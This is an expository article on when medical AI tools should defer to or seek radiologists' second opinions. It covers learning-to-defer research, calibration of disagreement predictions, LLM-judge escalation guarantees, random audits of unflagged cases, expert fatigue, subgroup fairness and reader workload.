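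A group with no errors in a test set may still have errors on new images. If an algorithm makes no mistakes on 500 images, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. On a second set of images with noisier labels, the error-free share when images were ranked by the predicted difference dropped from 24% to 10%, because one of three training runs ranked two misread images near the front.

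Where a radiologist must sign every report, automation can't free up radiologists' readings for second opinions, because every image needs at least one reading. The department still has to choose which images get its limited number of second opinions.

### Options between handover and full advice

Deferral systems have usually either answered a case themselves or handed it to a human. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) adds a third option, giving the case to a radiologist who sees the AI's output. A router chooses among the three, and the best router learned to predict whether the AI alone, the radiologist alone, and the radiologist with the AI's output would each be right.

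Sun and colleagues used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance, which makes this one of the few tests of learning to defer on real medical readings. The AI gave answers for 14 findings. Because different radiologists had read different images, the researchers pooled their answers into one "expert" for each condition. The AI alone was right on 92.0% of the labels, while the radiologists were right on 91.9% without AI assistance and 92.3% with it. The three-option router reached 97.5% while deferring 38.2% of cases, compared with 92.0% for an ordinary two-option router.

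This is a large improvement, but a router that received only the name of the finding also reached 97.5%. For each finding, that router makes the same choice for every patient, such as the AI for one finding and a guided radiologist for another. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the readers have different strengths on different findings, but little evidence that software can pick out the individual X-rays that need a human. The router may also save less work than promised, because if it defers the same five or so findings on every X-ray, a radiologist still has to open every X-ray.

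The comparison with the two-option router is hard to interpret. The three-option router keeps the AI's answer on every label it doesn't defer, so the whole gain of 5.5 percentage points comes from the 38.2% of labels it defers. On those labels, the radiologists it chose must have been about 14 points more accurate than the AI. Guidance barely changed the radiologists' average accuracy, so perhaps it made them much better on a few findings and worse on others. Or the two-option router may have failed to learn a useful way to divide the labels, even though one existed. Sun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted the small dataset, and if so, the result overstates what guidance adds.

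The three-option router also did better than the two-option router on two larger collections of chest X-rays, scoring 98.8% against 95.0% on CheXpert and 96.9% against 95.3% on VinDr-CXR. However, the researchers simulated both the AI and the effect of its guidance in these tests.

A radiologist might benefit from information besides the AI's answer. In the work on expert-conditional advice by Montreuil and colleagues, first released in March 2026, the software chooses an expert and what extra information, if any, to show that expert. It chooses before receiving the advice and aims to minimize errors plus fees. All the choices of a decision-support tool can be described this way, with the radiologist as the expert and the possible advice being nothing (a handover), the tool's mark, a colleague's reading, or both.

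The researchers train the system by using one expert without advice as a reference and estimating the errors of every other combination relative to it, as in the earlier example of the expert who is wrong 20% of the time. They know the reference's result for every training case, so they can still train on cases with missing advice.

The experts in both experiments were models rather than people. In one, three language models judged factual claims, with or without passages from four kinds of search. With a medium penalty for requesting advice, the new training method had an average loss of 0.576, compared with 0.584 for a standard way of training on all the combinations of expert and advice, and 0.627 for learning to defer without advice. In the other, three fraud detectors could request extra data about a transaction, and the corresponding losses were 0.253, 0.258 and 0.273. Most of the gain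 in both experiments came from access to advice, and the new training method added a little more.

Montreuil and colleagues also prove that a natural way of training such a system can make it choose the wrong expert. Suppose expert A has an expected loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while expert B has an expected loss of 0.20 either way. The best choice is A without advice. But a system trained by multiplying a training loss for the choice of expert by a training loss for the choice of advice can end up ranking each expert by 2√(uv), where u and v are the expert's expected losses without and with advice. A then scores 0.60 and B scores 0.40, so the system picks B for its lower score. A radiologist who is excellent alone but easily misled by the tool could lose cases to a mediocre colleague in this way, even though the system could have hidden the tool's answer from her.

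A hospital would struggle to collect the training data. The researchers could run the same model on the same case with and without advice, but a radiologist who has seen the tool's mark can't then read the image as if she hadn't. The hospital would have to record her reading before showing her the mark, or hide the mark on a random sample of cases.

The value of an expert's answer also depends on what one does with it. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, the software either uses its own numerical prediction or pays for an expert's answer and corrects it:

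final answer = expert's answer + correction(expert's answer − software's prediction)

The software sets the correction function before it sees the answer. Suppose a thermometer reads 2 degrees too high, with random errors of about 0.5 degrees. Its average squared error is 4.25, which falls to 0.25 once the software subtracts the 2 degrees. If the software's own prediction has a squared error of 2 and taking a reading adds a penalty of 1, a reading is worth taking only if the software corrects it.

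During training, the software fits the correction that best predicts the expert's remaining error, using both that expert's record and a pattern shared across experts. It then checks whether the estimated error after a good correction, plus the fee, is lower than the error of its own prediction. It treats experts with short records more favorably, because their early results partly reflect a correction that it has not finished learning.

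The tests used one synthetic data stream and three weather data streams, with models or simulated sensors as the experts. The method's total cost was about 2% to 7% lower than that of the best of seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. On one weather stream, the share of rounds in which the method bought an answer fell from 96% to 0.1% as the price rose fiftyfold. When the researchers gave another standard method for choosing experts the same ability to correct answers, that method did as well as the new one on three of the four streams, so the correction seems to have mattered more than the new way of deciding when to ask.

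This method relies on regular feedback, which weather forecasters get because they learn the true temperature every day. A hospital, however, may never learn whether a patient it sent home had a small tumour. The principle still applies to second opinions, because a radiologist who knows that a colleague calls nearly everything abnormal can take that into account.

### Does hiding the answer restore the reader's own judgement?

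The calculations so far have assumed that a radiologist who doesn't see the tool's answer performs as she would if the tool didn't exist. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) gave early evidence against this assumption, from experiments with wildlife conservation data. People's accuracy changed significantly depending on the messages they received about the AI's prediction and its decision to defer.

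*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding predictions that might mislead clinicians partly offset the harm from an inaccurate AI. But when clinicians knew the AI was abstaining, they made significantly more false negative errors, which in diagnosis means missed disease. Suppose withholding the answer prevents six false alarms per 1,000 patients but adds two missed diseases. It then does more good than harm only if a missed disease is less than three times as bad as a false alarm.

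*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses whether to consult a person, what to show that person and how to combine the two answers. The system learns the likely outcome of each choice from past interactions, so it doesn't need retraining when the cost of consulting people changes.

One experiment used a model of human behaviour, fitted to real interactions, to simulate people's responses. In recognising sarcasm, the AI alone was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 72.2% when a simulated person was consulted on every case and shown the AI's unaltered advice. When there was no penalty for consulting people, the best version of the system did so in 9.9% of cases and was right 80.6% of the time. On a task about art, it did no better than the AI alone. The system could choose what to show people,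 including altered confidence scores. A hospital could hardly justify showing a radiologist a false confidence score, but it could use the same approach to choose between showing the AI's actual answer and showing nothing.

### Choosing between the three options

A hospital should first work out whether the responsible decision-maker is more accurate with or without the tool's answer, weighting missed disease and false alarms according to how serious each is. It should then work out whether a second opinion would improve the better of those two decisions enough to justify getting one. Some cases call for both withholding the tool's answer and getting a second opinion, such as an unusual image on which the tool is unreliable and the radiologist is unsure.

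The first step needs fewer cases when the difference is large. Suppose a hospital hides the tool's answer on a random half of the cases of one kind and adjudicates all of them. It needs about 70 cases in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the drop from 97% to 83.5% in the odd-angle example, but about 1,350 in each half to have the same chance of detecting a drop from 93% to 90%. A hospital can therefore reasonably show the answer by default and withhold it only on kinds of case where it has reason to expect a large difference.

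| Choice | When to make it | Estimates required |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the case with the responsible decision-maker, with the tool's answer in view | The answer makes her more accurate on this kind of case, and a second opinion would not be worth its cost | Her accuracy with and without the answer; the expected benefit and cost of a second opinion |
| Ask another expert | The expected reduction in harm exceeds the cost of the reading and of settling any difference | Predicted disagreement between the expert and her decision; how often a disagreement corrects or spoils that decision; the costs of errors and readings |
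| Withhold the tool's answer | She is more accurate without it, even when she knows that the tool has held back | The tool's accuracy on this kind of case; her accuracy without the answer; how often she accepts the tool's answer when it is right and when it is wrong |

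## Testing the rule before and during use

An asking threshold is only as reliable as the probabilities the tool compares with it. A hospital can check those probabilities before the tool first asks for a second opinion, and has to keep checking them afterwards because readers, scanners and patients change.

### Checking the probabilities before use

The hospital first needs a pilot set of cases from its own patients. For each case, one radiologist makes a decision while seeing the tool's recommendation, and a colleague reads the same image without seeing the recommendation or the first radiologist's decision. The hospital then randomly divides the patients into three sets. It uses the first to check and correct the probabilities, the second to choose the threshold for asking for a second opinion, and the third for a single final test.

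To check the probabilities, the hospital groups the cases by predicted probability of disagreement and counts how often the colleague disagreed in each group. Here are invented results for 2,000 X-rays at a hospital that plans to ask for a second opinion when that probability is above 10%.

| Predicted disagreement | Cases | Average prediction | Observed disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1,200 | 3% | 38 (3%) |
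| 5–10% | 500 | 7% | 60 (12%) |
| 10–20% | 200 | 14% | 40 (20%) |
| Above 20% | 100 | 30% | 33 (33%) |

The model predicts well at both ends, where a small error would not change what the tool does. It predicts badly in the second band, just below the threshold. Colleagues disagreed on 12% of the X-rays in that band, so the tool should ask for a second opinion on them, but it would ask about none. The predictions in the third band are also too low, but this does no harm because the tool asks anyway.

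The bands near the threshold need the most cases. With 60 disagreements in 500 X-rays, the true rate in the second band is probably between 9% and 15%. With 6 in 50, it could be from about 5% to 24%, and the hospital would not know whether the tool should ask for a second opinion. The hospital can collect extra double readings near the threshold without distorting the result, because the rate within a band doesn't depend on how many cases the other bands contain. If the tool picks the expert most likely to disagree, the hospital should check the estimates for the experts the tool picked, because the highest of several estimates tends to be too high.

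Recalibration replaces each stated probability with one that matches the observed rates. The simplest method shifts all the probabilities up or down together, but here that would correct the middle of the range and make the ends less accurate. Isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never decreases, would barely change the ends and would raise 7% to about 12%. A flexible curve can also fit chance patterns in the sample, so the hospital should check the corrected probabilities on cases not used to fit the curve.

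If the threshold comes from the costs of errors and readings, the hospital can now apply it. If the hospital instead tries several thresholds and keeps the one with the best results, part of that threshold's advantage will be luck. Suppose ten thresholds are equally good, and each measured error rate has a standard error of one percentage point. The best of the ten will look up to about 1.5 points better than it is, so the final test needs cases that weren't used to choose the threshold. Published studies don't always take this precaution. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, found three simulations that had not fixed the AI's threshold in advance.

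### How *Trust or Escalate* guarantees a rate of agreement

A hospital may also want to limit how often a colleague would disagree with the decisions on which the tool requests no second opinion, for example to at most 5% of them. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) showed how to obtain such a limit for a different task. They used language models to judge which of two texts people would prefer, such as two chatbot answers to the same question. A model gives its verdict if it is confident enough. Otherwise, the pair goes to a stronger model, and if no model is confident enough, the system abstains.

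The method needs a confidence score for each verdict. Jung and colleagues found that the models' own probabilities were much too high. Their alternative, simulated annotators, gives the model a few of one person's recorded preferences and has it predict that person's choice on the new pair. It repeats this with examples from other people, typically five examples from each of five people, and averages the probabilities. The confidence score is the average for the leading answer, so it falls when the simulated annotators disagree.

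On one set of chatbot answers, using recorded preferences to simulate people cut GPT-4's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and actual agreement, from 0.217 to 0.095. Most of that improvement probably didn't come from simulating real people, because the error still fell to 0.113 when the researchers replaced the recorded preferences with coin flips. On a set of summaries, real preferences mattered more, with an error of 0.039 compared with 0.079 for coin flips.

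The guarantee comes from the next step, which needs a calibration set of pairs that people have already judged. The user chooses the highest acceptable rate of disagreement, say 15%, and the acceptable risk that the method fails to deliver it, say 10%. The method then tries confidence thresholds in order, from strictest to loosest. At each one, it counts the n pairs above the threshold and the k verdicts among them that differ from the human majority. It then calculates an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement:

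upper limit = the largest rate R for which P(k or fewer disagreements in n pairs, given R) ≥ 10%

If the upper limit is at most 15%, the method accepts the threshold and moves to the next. At the first failure, it stops and keeps the last threshold that passed.

| Confidence threshold | Pairs above it | Disagreements | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 7 (7.0%) | 11.5% | Accept |
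| 0.90 | 200 | 20 (10.0%) | 13.3% | Accept |
| 0.85 | 300 | 40 (13.3%) | 16.2% | Stop |

The method therefore uses 0.90. At 0.85 the observed rate is still below 15%, but 300 pairs are too few to rule out a true rate above 15%.

Trying many thresholds normally raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. Testing them in a fixed order avoids this. The method can end up with a bad threshold only if it accepts the first bad one it tests, and the upper limit keeps the chance of that to at most 10%. With several models in a chain, Jung and colleagues divide the 10% among them.

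One test of the method used Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations in which people compared pairs of chatbot answers. When GPT-4 judged every pair, it agreed with people 77.8% of the time. A chain of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged 79.1% of the pairs and agreed with people on over 80% of those. The two cheaper models gave 88.1% of the chain's verdicts. The rise in agreement is small for a system that leaves a fifth of the pairs undecided. The main gains were lower cost and reliably meeting the target for agreement.

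The method's reliability is clearest at a target of 85%. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, it met that target 91.0% of the time, as promised, and gave verdicts on 63.2% of the pairs. Trusting GPT-4's stated confidence met the target 0.1% of the time. Using GPT-4 with the loosest threshold whose observed rate was high enough, with no margin for chance, met it 54.4% of the time. A hospital that picks its asking threshold from raw pilot results would be using this last method.

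To adapt the method, a hospital would replace the model's verdict with the radiologist's decision, human preferences with a colleague's independent reading, and high confidence with low predicted disagreement. Suppose the hospital wants at most 5% disagreement among the unflagged cases and accepts a 10% risk of failure. Then 6 disagreements in 200 double readings would not be enough evidence, because the upper limit on the disagreement rate is 5.2%. At the same rate, 9 in 300 would be enough, because the larger sample brings the upper limit below 5%.

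### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee concerns agreement, and people can agree on a poor answer. Jung and colleagues give an example in which the question is who Nikola Tesla was. One answer is short and accurate, while the other is longer, calls Tesla "she" and says she discovered alternating current. Every human annotator preferred the longer answer, and so did the model, so the pair counts as a complete success. In a hospital, the same guarantee would hold if the radiologist and her colleague missed the same tumour.

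The limit also applies only to the average over all the unflagged cases, so disagreement can be well above it for one scanner or one group of patients. Calibration also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. Jung and colleagues tested this assumption by calibrating on answers from one set of chatbots and testing on answers from others. The method still met an 80% target in 90.8% of runs. But the users and the kind of question stayed the same, so this was a milder change than moving a tool from a screening clinic to an emergency department.

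Later tests have been less favourable. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, ran the method with newer models and a target of 85% agreement. In one chain of models, it met the target in about 90% of runs on two datasets, as promised, but in only 73.6% on a set of summaries and 46.9% on a set of answers rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. They attribute the shortfall to the confidence score, because in their data higher confidence did not always go with more agreement. A score that they trained to rank cases better raised the two low figures to 79.2% and 51.6%, still far short of 90%.

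Poor ranking can't fully explain the shortfall, because the argument for testing in a fixed order holds however badly the score ranks cases, provided that the thresholds are set in advance. Poor ranking should make the test stop early and leave more cases undecided. The shortfall may come from how the test was run, such as by skipping strict thresholds that very few cases exceed, or from chance variation in the test data. A hospital using the method should therefore confirm the result on its third set of cases, despite the theorem's guarantee.

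*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure when the model had to pick the best of ten answers. Versions of the one-step method met a target of 81% agreement in only 48% to 79% of runs. The paper's two-step method first makes a shortlist that very probably contains the answer people prefer, then either picks from the shortlist or abstains. It met the target in at least 90% of runs. A tool that chooses among ten diagnoses might need the same two steps. Li and colleagues warn against treating such guarantees as "absolute correctness certificates".

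*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes the method closest to a second opinion. Its system evaluates uncertain cases in a second way before giving up. The limit on errors still holds for the verdicts it accepts, and it accepts more verdicts than it would with only one way of evaluating cases.

Other recent papers deal with changing conditions. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests monitoring recent cases and recalibrating once they have drifted by a set amount. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each known type of case and uses a cautious one for unfamiliar inputs. For an asking rule, the cautious choice would be to ask more often, for example in the first weeks after a new scanner arrives.

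### The disagreements that nobody sees

Once the tool is in use, the hospital gets second readings mainly on the cases that the tool flags. Suppose it flags 1,000 of 10,000 X-rays, and colleagues disagree on 400 of them. The hospital would know from its records that 40% of the requests found a disagreement, but not how many disagreements remain among the other 9,000 X-rays. If there are 45, the tool's detection rate is 90%. If there are 900, it is 31%.

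The same gap appears wherever a system decides which answers someone checks. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies software that either keeps a language model's answer or sends the question to an expert, where the correct answer is revealed only if the expert is asked. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers software changes that a company releases without a live experiment because earlier tests looked good. It proves that these releases can't show whether the rule for skipping experiments keeps its promised error rate, and proposes running the experiment anyway on a random fraction of them.

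*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), an audit of AI-generated labels for job postings, shows how much the unflagged cases can matter. The labels were about 95% right on the postings the AI flagged. But the statistical estimate based on the labels was nearly 40% too low, mostly because of postings the AI should have flagged and didn't. Checking only the flagged postings would have missed most of the error.

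A hospital can fill the gap with random audits, in which a colleague reads a random sample of the unflagged cases. If a share d of the unflagged cases hides a disagreement, the chance that n audits find at least one is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

With d = 2%, 149 audits give a 95% chance of finding at least one, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. The same chance requires 299 audits with d = 1% and 598 with d = 0.5%. A department with time for 60 second opinions a day could reserve ten of them for audits and finish 149 in 15 days.

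Finding one disagreement shows that some exist, but not how many. Suppose 150 audits of the 9,000 unflagged X-rays find 3 disagreements, or 2%. The best estimate is then 180 hidden disagreements, which gives a detection rate of 400/580, or 69%. But with only 150 audits, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 91%. Estimating a hidden disagreement rate of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 audits, and reliably distinguishing 2% from 4% takes about 400. Audits should therefore continue for as long as the tool is in use, with the results added up over months.

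*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes the same problem in disease testing, where doctors often confirm only the positive results. In its example, only 97 of the 6,745 people who tested negative (under 2%) had a confirmatory test. The usual statistical corrections fail when such a sample contains few missed cases, and the remedy is a random sample large enough to include more of them.

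Audits already exist in lung cancer screening. *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program* (Babar, Selby and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that reports about 85% of the screening scans in England. The company draws a random 5% of the scans reported as negative, balanced across sites and radiologists, and has another radiologist review each one. If the reviewer has a concern, a panel of experienced readers judges the scan. The company took the 5% figure from a trial in Yorkshire, where reviewers found only 1% of the sampled negative scans unsatisfactory.

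The company's reviewers can see the original report, which may make them more likely to agree with it. Showing them the report is reasonable for catching serious errors, but an audit of an asking rule has to measure what a colleague would have said independently, so the second reader should not see the first report. The second reader also should not know whether the case is an audit or a real request, because a colleague who knows that the tool flagged an image may look harder for something to dispute.

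The audit can sample some unflagged cases at a higher rate than others. A hospital could audit 5% of the cases just below the threshold and 1% of the rest, then count each audited case as 20 or 100 cases, respectively, when it estimates the total. Every unflagged case must have some chance of selection, or the hospital still won't know how the tool performs on the cases it excludes.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

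Random audits find hidden disagreements, but no number of them will find errors that everyone shares. If the tool, the radiologist and the colleague all mistake an early tumour for a scar, the audit records an agreement.

A test can leave most of its cases unadjudicated. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* tested tools for detecting bleeding in the brain on 3,902 head scans. Two radiologists and all three tools called 3,517 of the scans negative. Only the other 385 went to adjudication, which confirmed 176 bleeds. Both radiologists had missed eight of those, and the study found them only because at least one tool flagged the scan. Any bleed that all five missed is still among the 3,517. If 0.5% of those scans contained one, there would be about 18 more.

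A bad outcome in a case on which everyone agreed is a sign of a shared mistake. A hospital can look for such cases by linking unflagged negative cases to later scans, biopsies and cancer registries. It should then have experts re-examine the original images, because some cancers were not visible at the time. Babar and colleagues cite NELSON, a large lung-screening trial, in which 50% of the cancers that appeared between screening rounds were visible on the earlier scan and 35% were not. Readers were at fault for missing the visible cancers, but those that were not visible mostly reflect the limits of the scan, and a second opinion would not have helped to find them.

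Outcomes arrive slowly. Only 1% to 1.5% of lung-screening scans reveal a cancer, and Babar and colleagues estimate that judging one radiologist by cancers found would take several years. Many studies don't collect outcomes, and in the breast-screening review, only seven of the 13 studies linked negative results to a cancer registry. A hospital that can't wait could send a small fraction of the audited images to a specialist panel, which may catch mistakes that ordinary colleagues share.

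Readers may agree with a tool more over time because they have learned when it is right or because they have begun to rely on it too much. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tracked how often eight readers accepted the findings of chest X-ray software over ten sessions. Agreement stayed level at one site, but at the other the fitted rate rose from about 70% to 83%. Luis and colleagues had no record of the true findings, so they could not tell which explanation applied. If an asking rule is based only on disagreement, both would look like progress.

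### When the experts change

A disagreement model is trained on experts' past readings, but experts' accuracy can change within a single day. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy women the radiologists correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

To see how this affects an asking rule, suppose the colleague stays at 82.7% and the two readers' errors are independent. They would disagree on 29% of healthy women early in the morning and 36% later. A model that receives only the image would predict 29% both times, so its predictions would be well calibrated at eight o'clock and too low by noon.

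Mou and colleagues built a learning-to-defer system that accounts for changes in the expert's reliability during a session. It keeps a running memory of the session, including whether the expert was right on the last deferred case, and uses it to decide whether to defer the next one. Standard learning to defer assumes that the expert's reliability stays constant.

The researchers tested the system with simulated experts. For chest X-rays, they took the pattern of a radiologist's working week from a study of fatigue and exaggerated it to make differences between methods visible. The AUC of the combined system rose from 0.792 to 0.836. For everyday pictures, they based the simulated experts on the accuracy of three real annotators, and the share of correct answers rose by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points. When the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were similar, though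 the smallest could have been due to chance.

Most of the gain came from knowing the expert's usual pattern. Removing all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced the gain by at most 0.36 percentage points on the everyday pictures, and a simpler version with a separate deferral rule for each point in the session did about as well. This is encouraging for hospitals, which often learn the correct answer late or never. Adding the hour and the length of the shift to a disagreement model might capture much of the benefit. Feedback mattered more when the expert deviated from the usual pattern, adding as much as 0.58 points when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly.

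The system observes the expert only on deferred cases, so if it stops deferring to a tired expert, it can't detect when that expert recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest still deferring occasionally to check. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) includes such exploration in its method because its system also gets feedback only on the option it selected. A hospital could use random audits for the same purpose with an asking rule.

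A change in the experts shows up as a growing gap between predicted and observed disagreement, often for one reader or one time of day. A running total makes the gap easier to spot. After each audited or flagged case, the hospital subtracts the predicted probability of disagreement from the total, then adds 1 if the readers disagreed. While the model is well calibrated, the total fluctuates around zero. If the model predicts 10% and the true rate has risen to 15%, the total rises by about 5 per 100 cases. After 400 cases it will be near 20, more than three times the variation expected by chance. Luis and colleagues used a similar chart to follow their readers' agreement with the software.

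Such a gap may also come from new scanners or a different mix of patients. Recalibrating on recent double readings corrects the probabilities in either case, but the hospital should find the cause first. If one radiologist is overtired, a shorter shift may help more than a lower threshold.

### When one threshold serves some patients worse

A model can be well calibrated across all patients but poorly calibrated for some groups of them. Suppose it predicts 8% disagreement for 1,000 similar-looking X-rays, and readers do disagree on 8% of them. But the rate is 7% for 900 of the patients and 17% for the other 100, who belong to a group that was rare in the training data. If the tool asks for a second opinion only when predicted disagreement is above 10%, it won't ask for one on any of the 1,000, although it should for the smaller group.

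*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gave an early warning that letting a model withhold uncertain answers can widen accuracy gaps between groups. As the confidence threshold rose, average accuracy improved on all five datasets tested. Accuracy for the worst-served group fell on a set of celebrity photographs. On three other datasets, including one of chest X-rays, it sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. On the fifth, which tested logical relations between sentences, it rose from 65% to 75% by the time the model was answering half the cases, while another group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%.

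The chest X-rays show how this happens. The model had to detect fluid around the lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube, so it could score well by detecting the tubes instead. It did worst on patients who had fluid but no tube, who may be the ones not yet treated. Suppose such a model is right about 40 of 100 of these patients, nearly always with low confidence, and wrong about 60, often with high confidence. If the threshold removes 35 right answers and 30 wrong ones, 5 of the remaining 35 are right, and accuracy falls from 40% to 14%.

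Jones and colleagues found that training a model to be about equally accurate for every group largely solved the problem, because a higher threshold then helped all of them. However, someone has to think of the groups and record each patient's group in the training data, and few hospitals would have thought to record "fluid but no tube".

Newer studies mostly confirm the concern. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), withholding uncertain predictions of income improved overall performance. But the model's rate of wrongly predicting a low income still differed between groups, and the largest gap, between white men and Black women, was 40 percentage points. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports that uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) adds that a confidence threshold withholds answers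 most often for the smallest groups.

If the model behind an asking rule overestimates how likely experts are to agree about a group of patients, those patients miss second opinions they need. If it underestimates this, they get more second opinions than they need, which takes readers' time and may lead to extra tests. A hospital can see unneeded second opinions in its request rates, but it can find missed ones only by auditing unflagged cases.

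Different request rates don't prove that a rule is unfair. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied software that predicts pupils' answers to school questions. The software withheld 19% to 22% of its predictions for each gender, but 15% to 18% for younger pupils and 22% to 29% for older ones. The paper attributes the age difference to how hard the predictions were. Equalizing the rates would require a separate threshold for each age group, and would mean withholding some good predictions for younger pupils or showing some poor ones for older pupils.

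A better sign of trouble is that groups have different rates of actual disagreement among audited, unflagged cases with the same predicted disagreement. General audits can miss this. If a group makes up 10% of patients, 149 random audits will include about 15 of its members. If 2% of the group's unflagged cases involve a disagreement, those 15 audits have only a 26% chance of finding one. The hospital should therefore set a number of audits for each group it has reason to worry about. Auditing 149 cases per group would give the same 95% chance in each.

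When the rates differ, the first remedy is to recalibrate the predictions separately for each group. In the example of the 1,000 X-rays, the predictions would become 7% and 17%, and the existing 10% threshold would then send the smaller group for second opinions. Separate thresholds make sense when a second opinion is worth more for one group than for another, for instance because a missed disease progresses faster. Recalibration doesn't help if colleagues share the same blind spot about a group, because their low disagreement will look like good care and only the patients' later outcomes can reveal the mistake.

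## How a threshold changes the amount of human work

A lower asking threshold catches more disagreements, but it also flags more cases on which everyone would have agreed. Suppose a chest X-ray tool answers 10,000 questions, such as whether a particular patient has a fracture, and radiologists disagree with 650 (6.5%) of the answers. A disagreement model with an 80% detection rate flags 520 of those 650. Its false-alarm rate determines how many of the other 9,350 it flags.

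| False-alarm rate | Real disagreements flagged | False alarms | All flags | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 520 | 94 | 614 | 85% |
| 3% | 520 | 281 | about 800 | 65% |
| 10% | 520 | 935 | 1,455 | 36% |

The model finds the same 520 disagreements in every row, but at a false-alarm rate of 10%, nearly two-thirds of its flags are false alarms that waste people's time.

There are about 14 agreements here for every disagreement, so false alarms dominate, as they did at the earlier clinic where 2% of X-rays were disputed. Raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point adds 94 flags, while raising the detection rate by one point adds six or seven. Once the false-alarm rate passes about 5.6%, most flags are false alarms.

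The flags that a lower threshold adds are usually less likely to be real disagreements than the average flag. Suppose lowering the threshold raises the detection rate from 80% to 90% and the false-alarm rate from 3% to 10%. This adds about 720 flags, of which only 65 (9%) are real disagreements. The share across all flags is still 38%, which makes the change look better than it is.

These counts are also per finding. If the tool assesses 20 findings per X-ray, the 10,000 findings come from only 500 patients, who get an average of 1.6 flags each at a false-alarm rate of 3% and 2.9 at 10%. If false alarms occurred at random, 43% of the X-rays would have at least one at the lower rate and 86% at the higher. They probably cluster on difficult images, which would lower both percentages.

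### A chest X-ray tool in Vietnam

The 6.5% comes from Sanchez, Alford and colleagues (2023), in *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction*, an early attempt to estimate how predicting disagreement would affect radiologists' workload. They used the records of 9,775 patients from a hospital in Nam Dinh, Vietnam, where radiologists read chest X-rays with a tool called DrAid, and compared the tool's answers with the radiologist's final report. The paper's text gives an average disagreement rate of 6.5%, but its table gives 5.34% and lists 6.54% as the average prevalence of the findings, so the figure in the text may be a mix-up. At 5.34%, the shares of real flags in the count above would be 60% and 31%, instead of 65% and 36%.

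Both averages combine findings that differ widely. The radiologist and the tool disagreed on 15.35% of answers about lung scars but only 1.20% of answers about a collapsed lung. With a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, 83% of the flags about scars would mark real disagreements, compared with 24% of those about collapsed lungs. An emergency such as a collapsed lung may well justify more false alarms.

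Sanchez and colleagues designed a display that sorts findings by predicted disagreement between the radiologist and the tool, by how serious the finding is, and by the tool's answer.

| Category | Which findings | What the radiologist does |
|---|---|---|
| Review Required | Serious, with predicted disagreement | Must answer yes or no before submitting the report |
| Quick Access | Less serious, with predicted disagreement | Looks at the list and adds a finding if she wants to |
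| Automatic Inclusion | The tool says present, with predicted agreement | Can remove the finding from the report |
| Searchable | The tool says absent, with predicted agreement | Can search for the finding and add it |

The system uses predicted disagreement only to decide how to display a finding. It requests a second opinion later, if the radiologist has actually disagreed with the tool about a serious finding and another model rates the tool's answer as trustworthy. It then asks the second reader whether the patient has the condition, without showing the tool's answer or the radiologist's.

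With this order, unlike the asking rules described so far, a false alarm can't send a colleague an X-ray on which nobody disagrees. It only makes the radiologist answer one more question. But the system never asks for help when the radiologist accepts a wrong answer from the tool, and a colleague who hadn't seen that answer would be best placed to catch the error.

### Where the extra work comes from

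To estimate workload, Sanchez and colleagues assigned each action a weight in units of roughly one second. A click counts as 1 and a search as 4. Considering a finding on the image ranges from 1 if the finding is only searchable to 4 if the system requires a review. They compared their display with an ordinary one that lists whatever the tool finds and leaves the rest searchable. Their weights imply the following workloads for a serious finding.

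| Situation | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and radiologist both say absent, but the model predicts disagreement | 1 | 5 |
| Tool says absent, radiologist says present, and the model predicts disagreement | 5 | 5 |
| Tool and radiologist both say present, and the model predicts agreement | 4.5 | 1.5 |

A false alarm adds four seconds. Correctly predicting that the radiologist will add a finding takes no extra time, because the forced review replaces a search. The time saved comes from findings that the system includes automatically. The radiologist no longer has to add these findings and is assumed to examine them for less than half as long. If radiologists examined them as carefully as before, much of the time saved would disappear.

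By default, the simulated disagreement model had a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, and 5% of disagreements about serious findings went to a second reader. The researchers then varied one setting at a time.

| Setting | Change in workload |
|---|---|
| Default | −4.8% |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | −9.55% |
| False-alarm rate of 10% | +12.04% |
| Detection rate of 30% | −7.8% |
| Detection rate of 95% | −3.5% |
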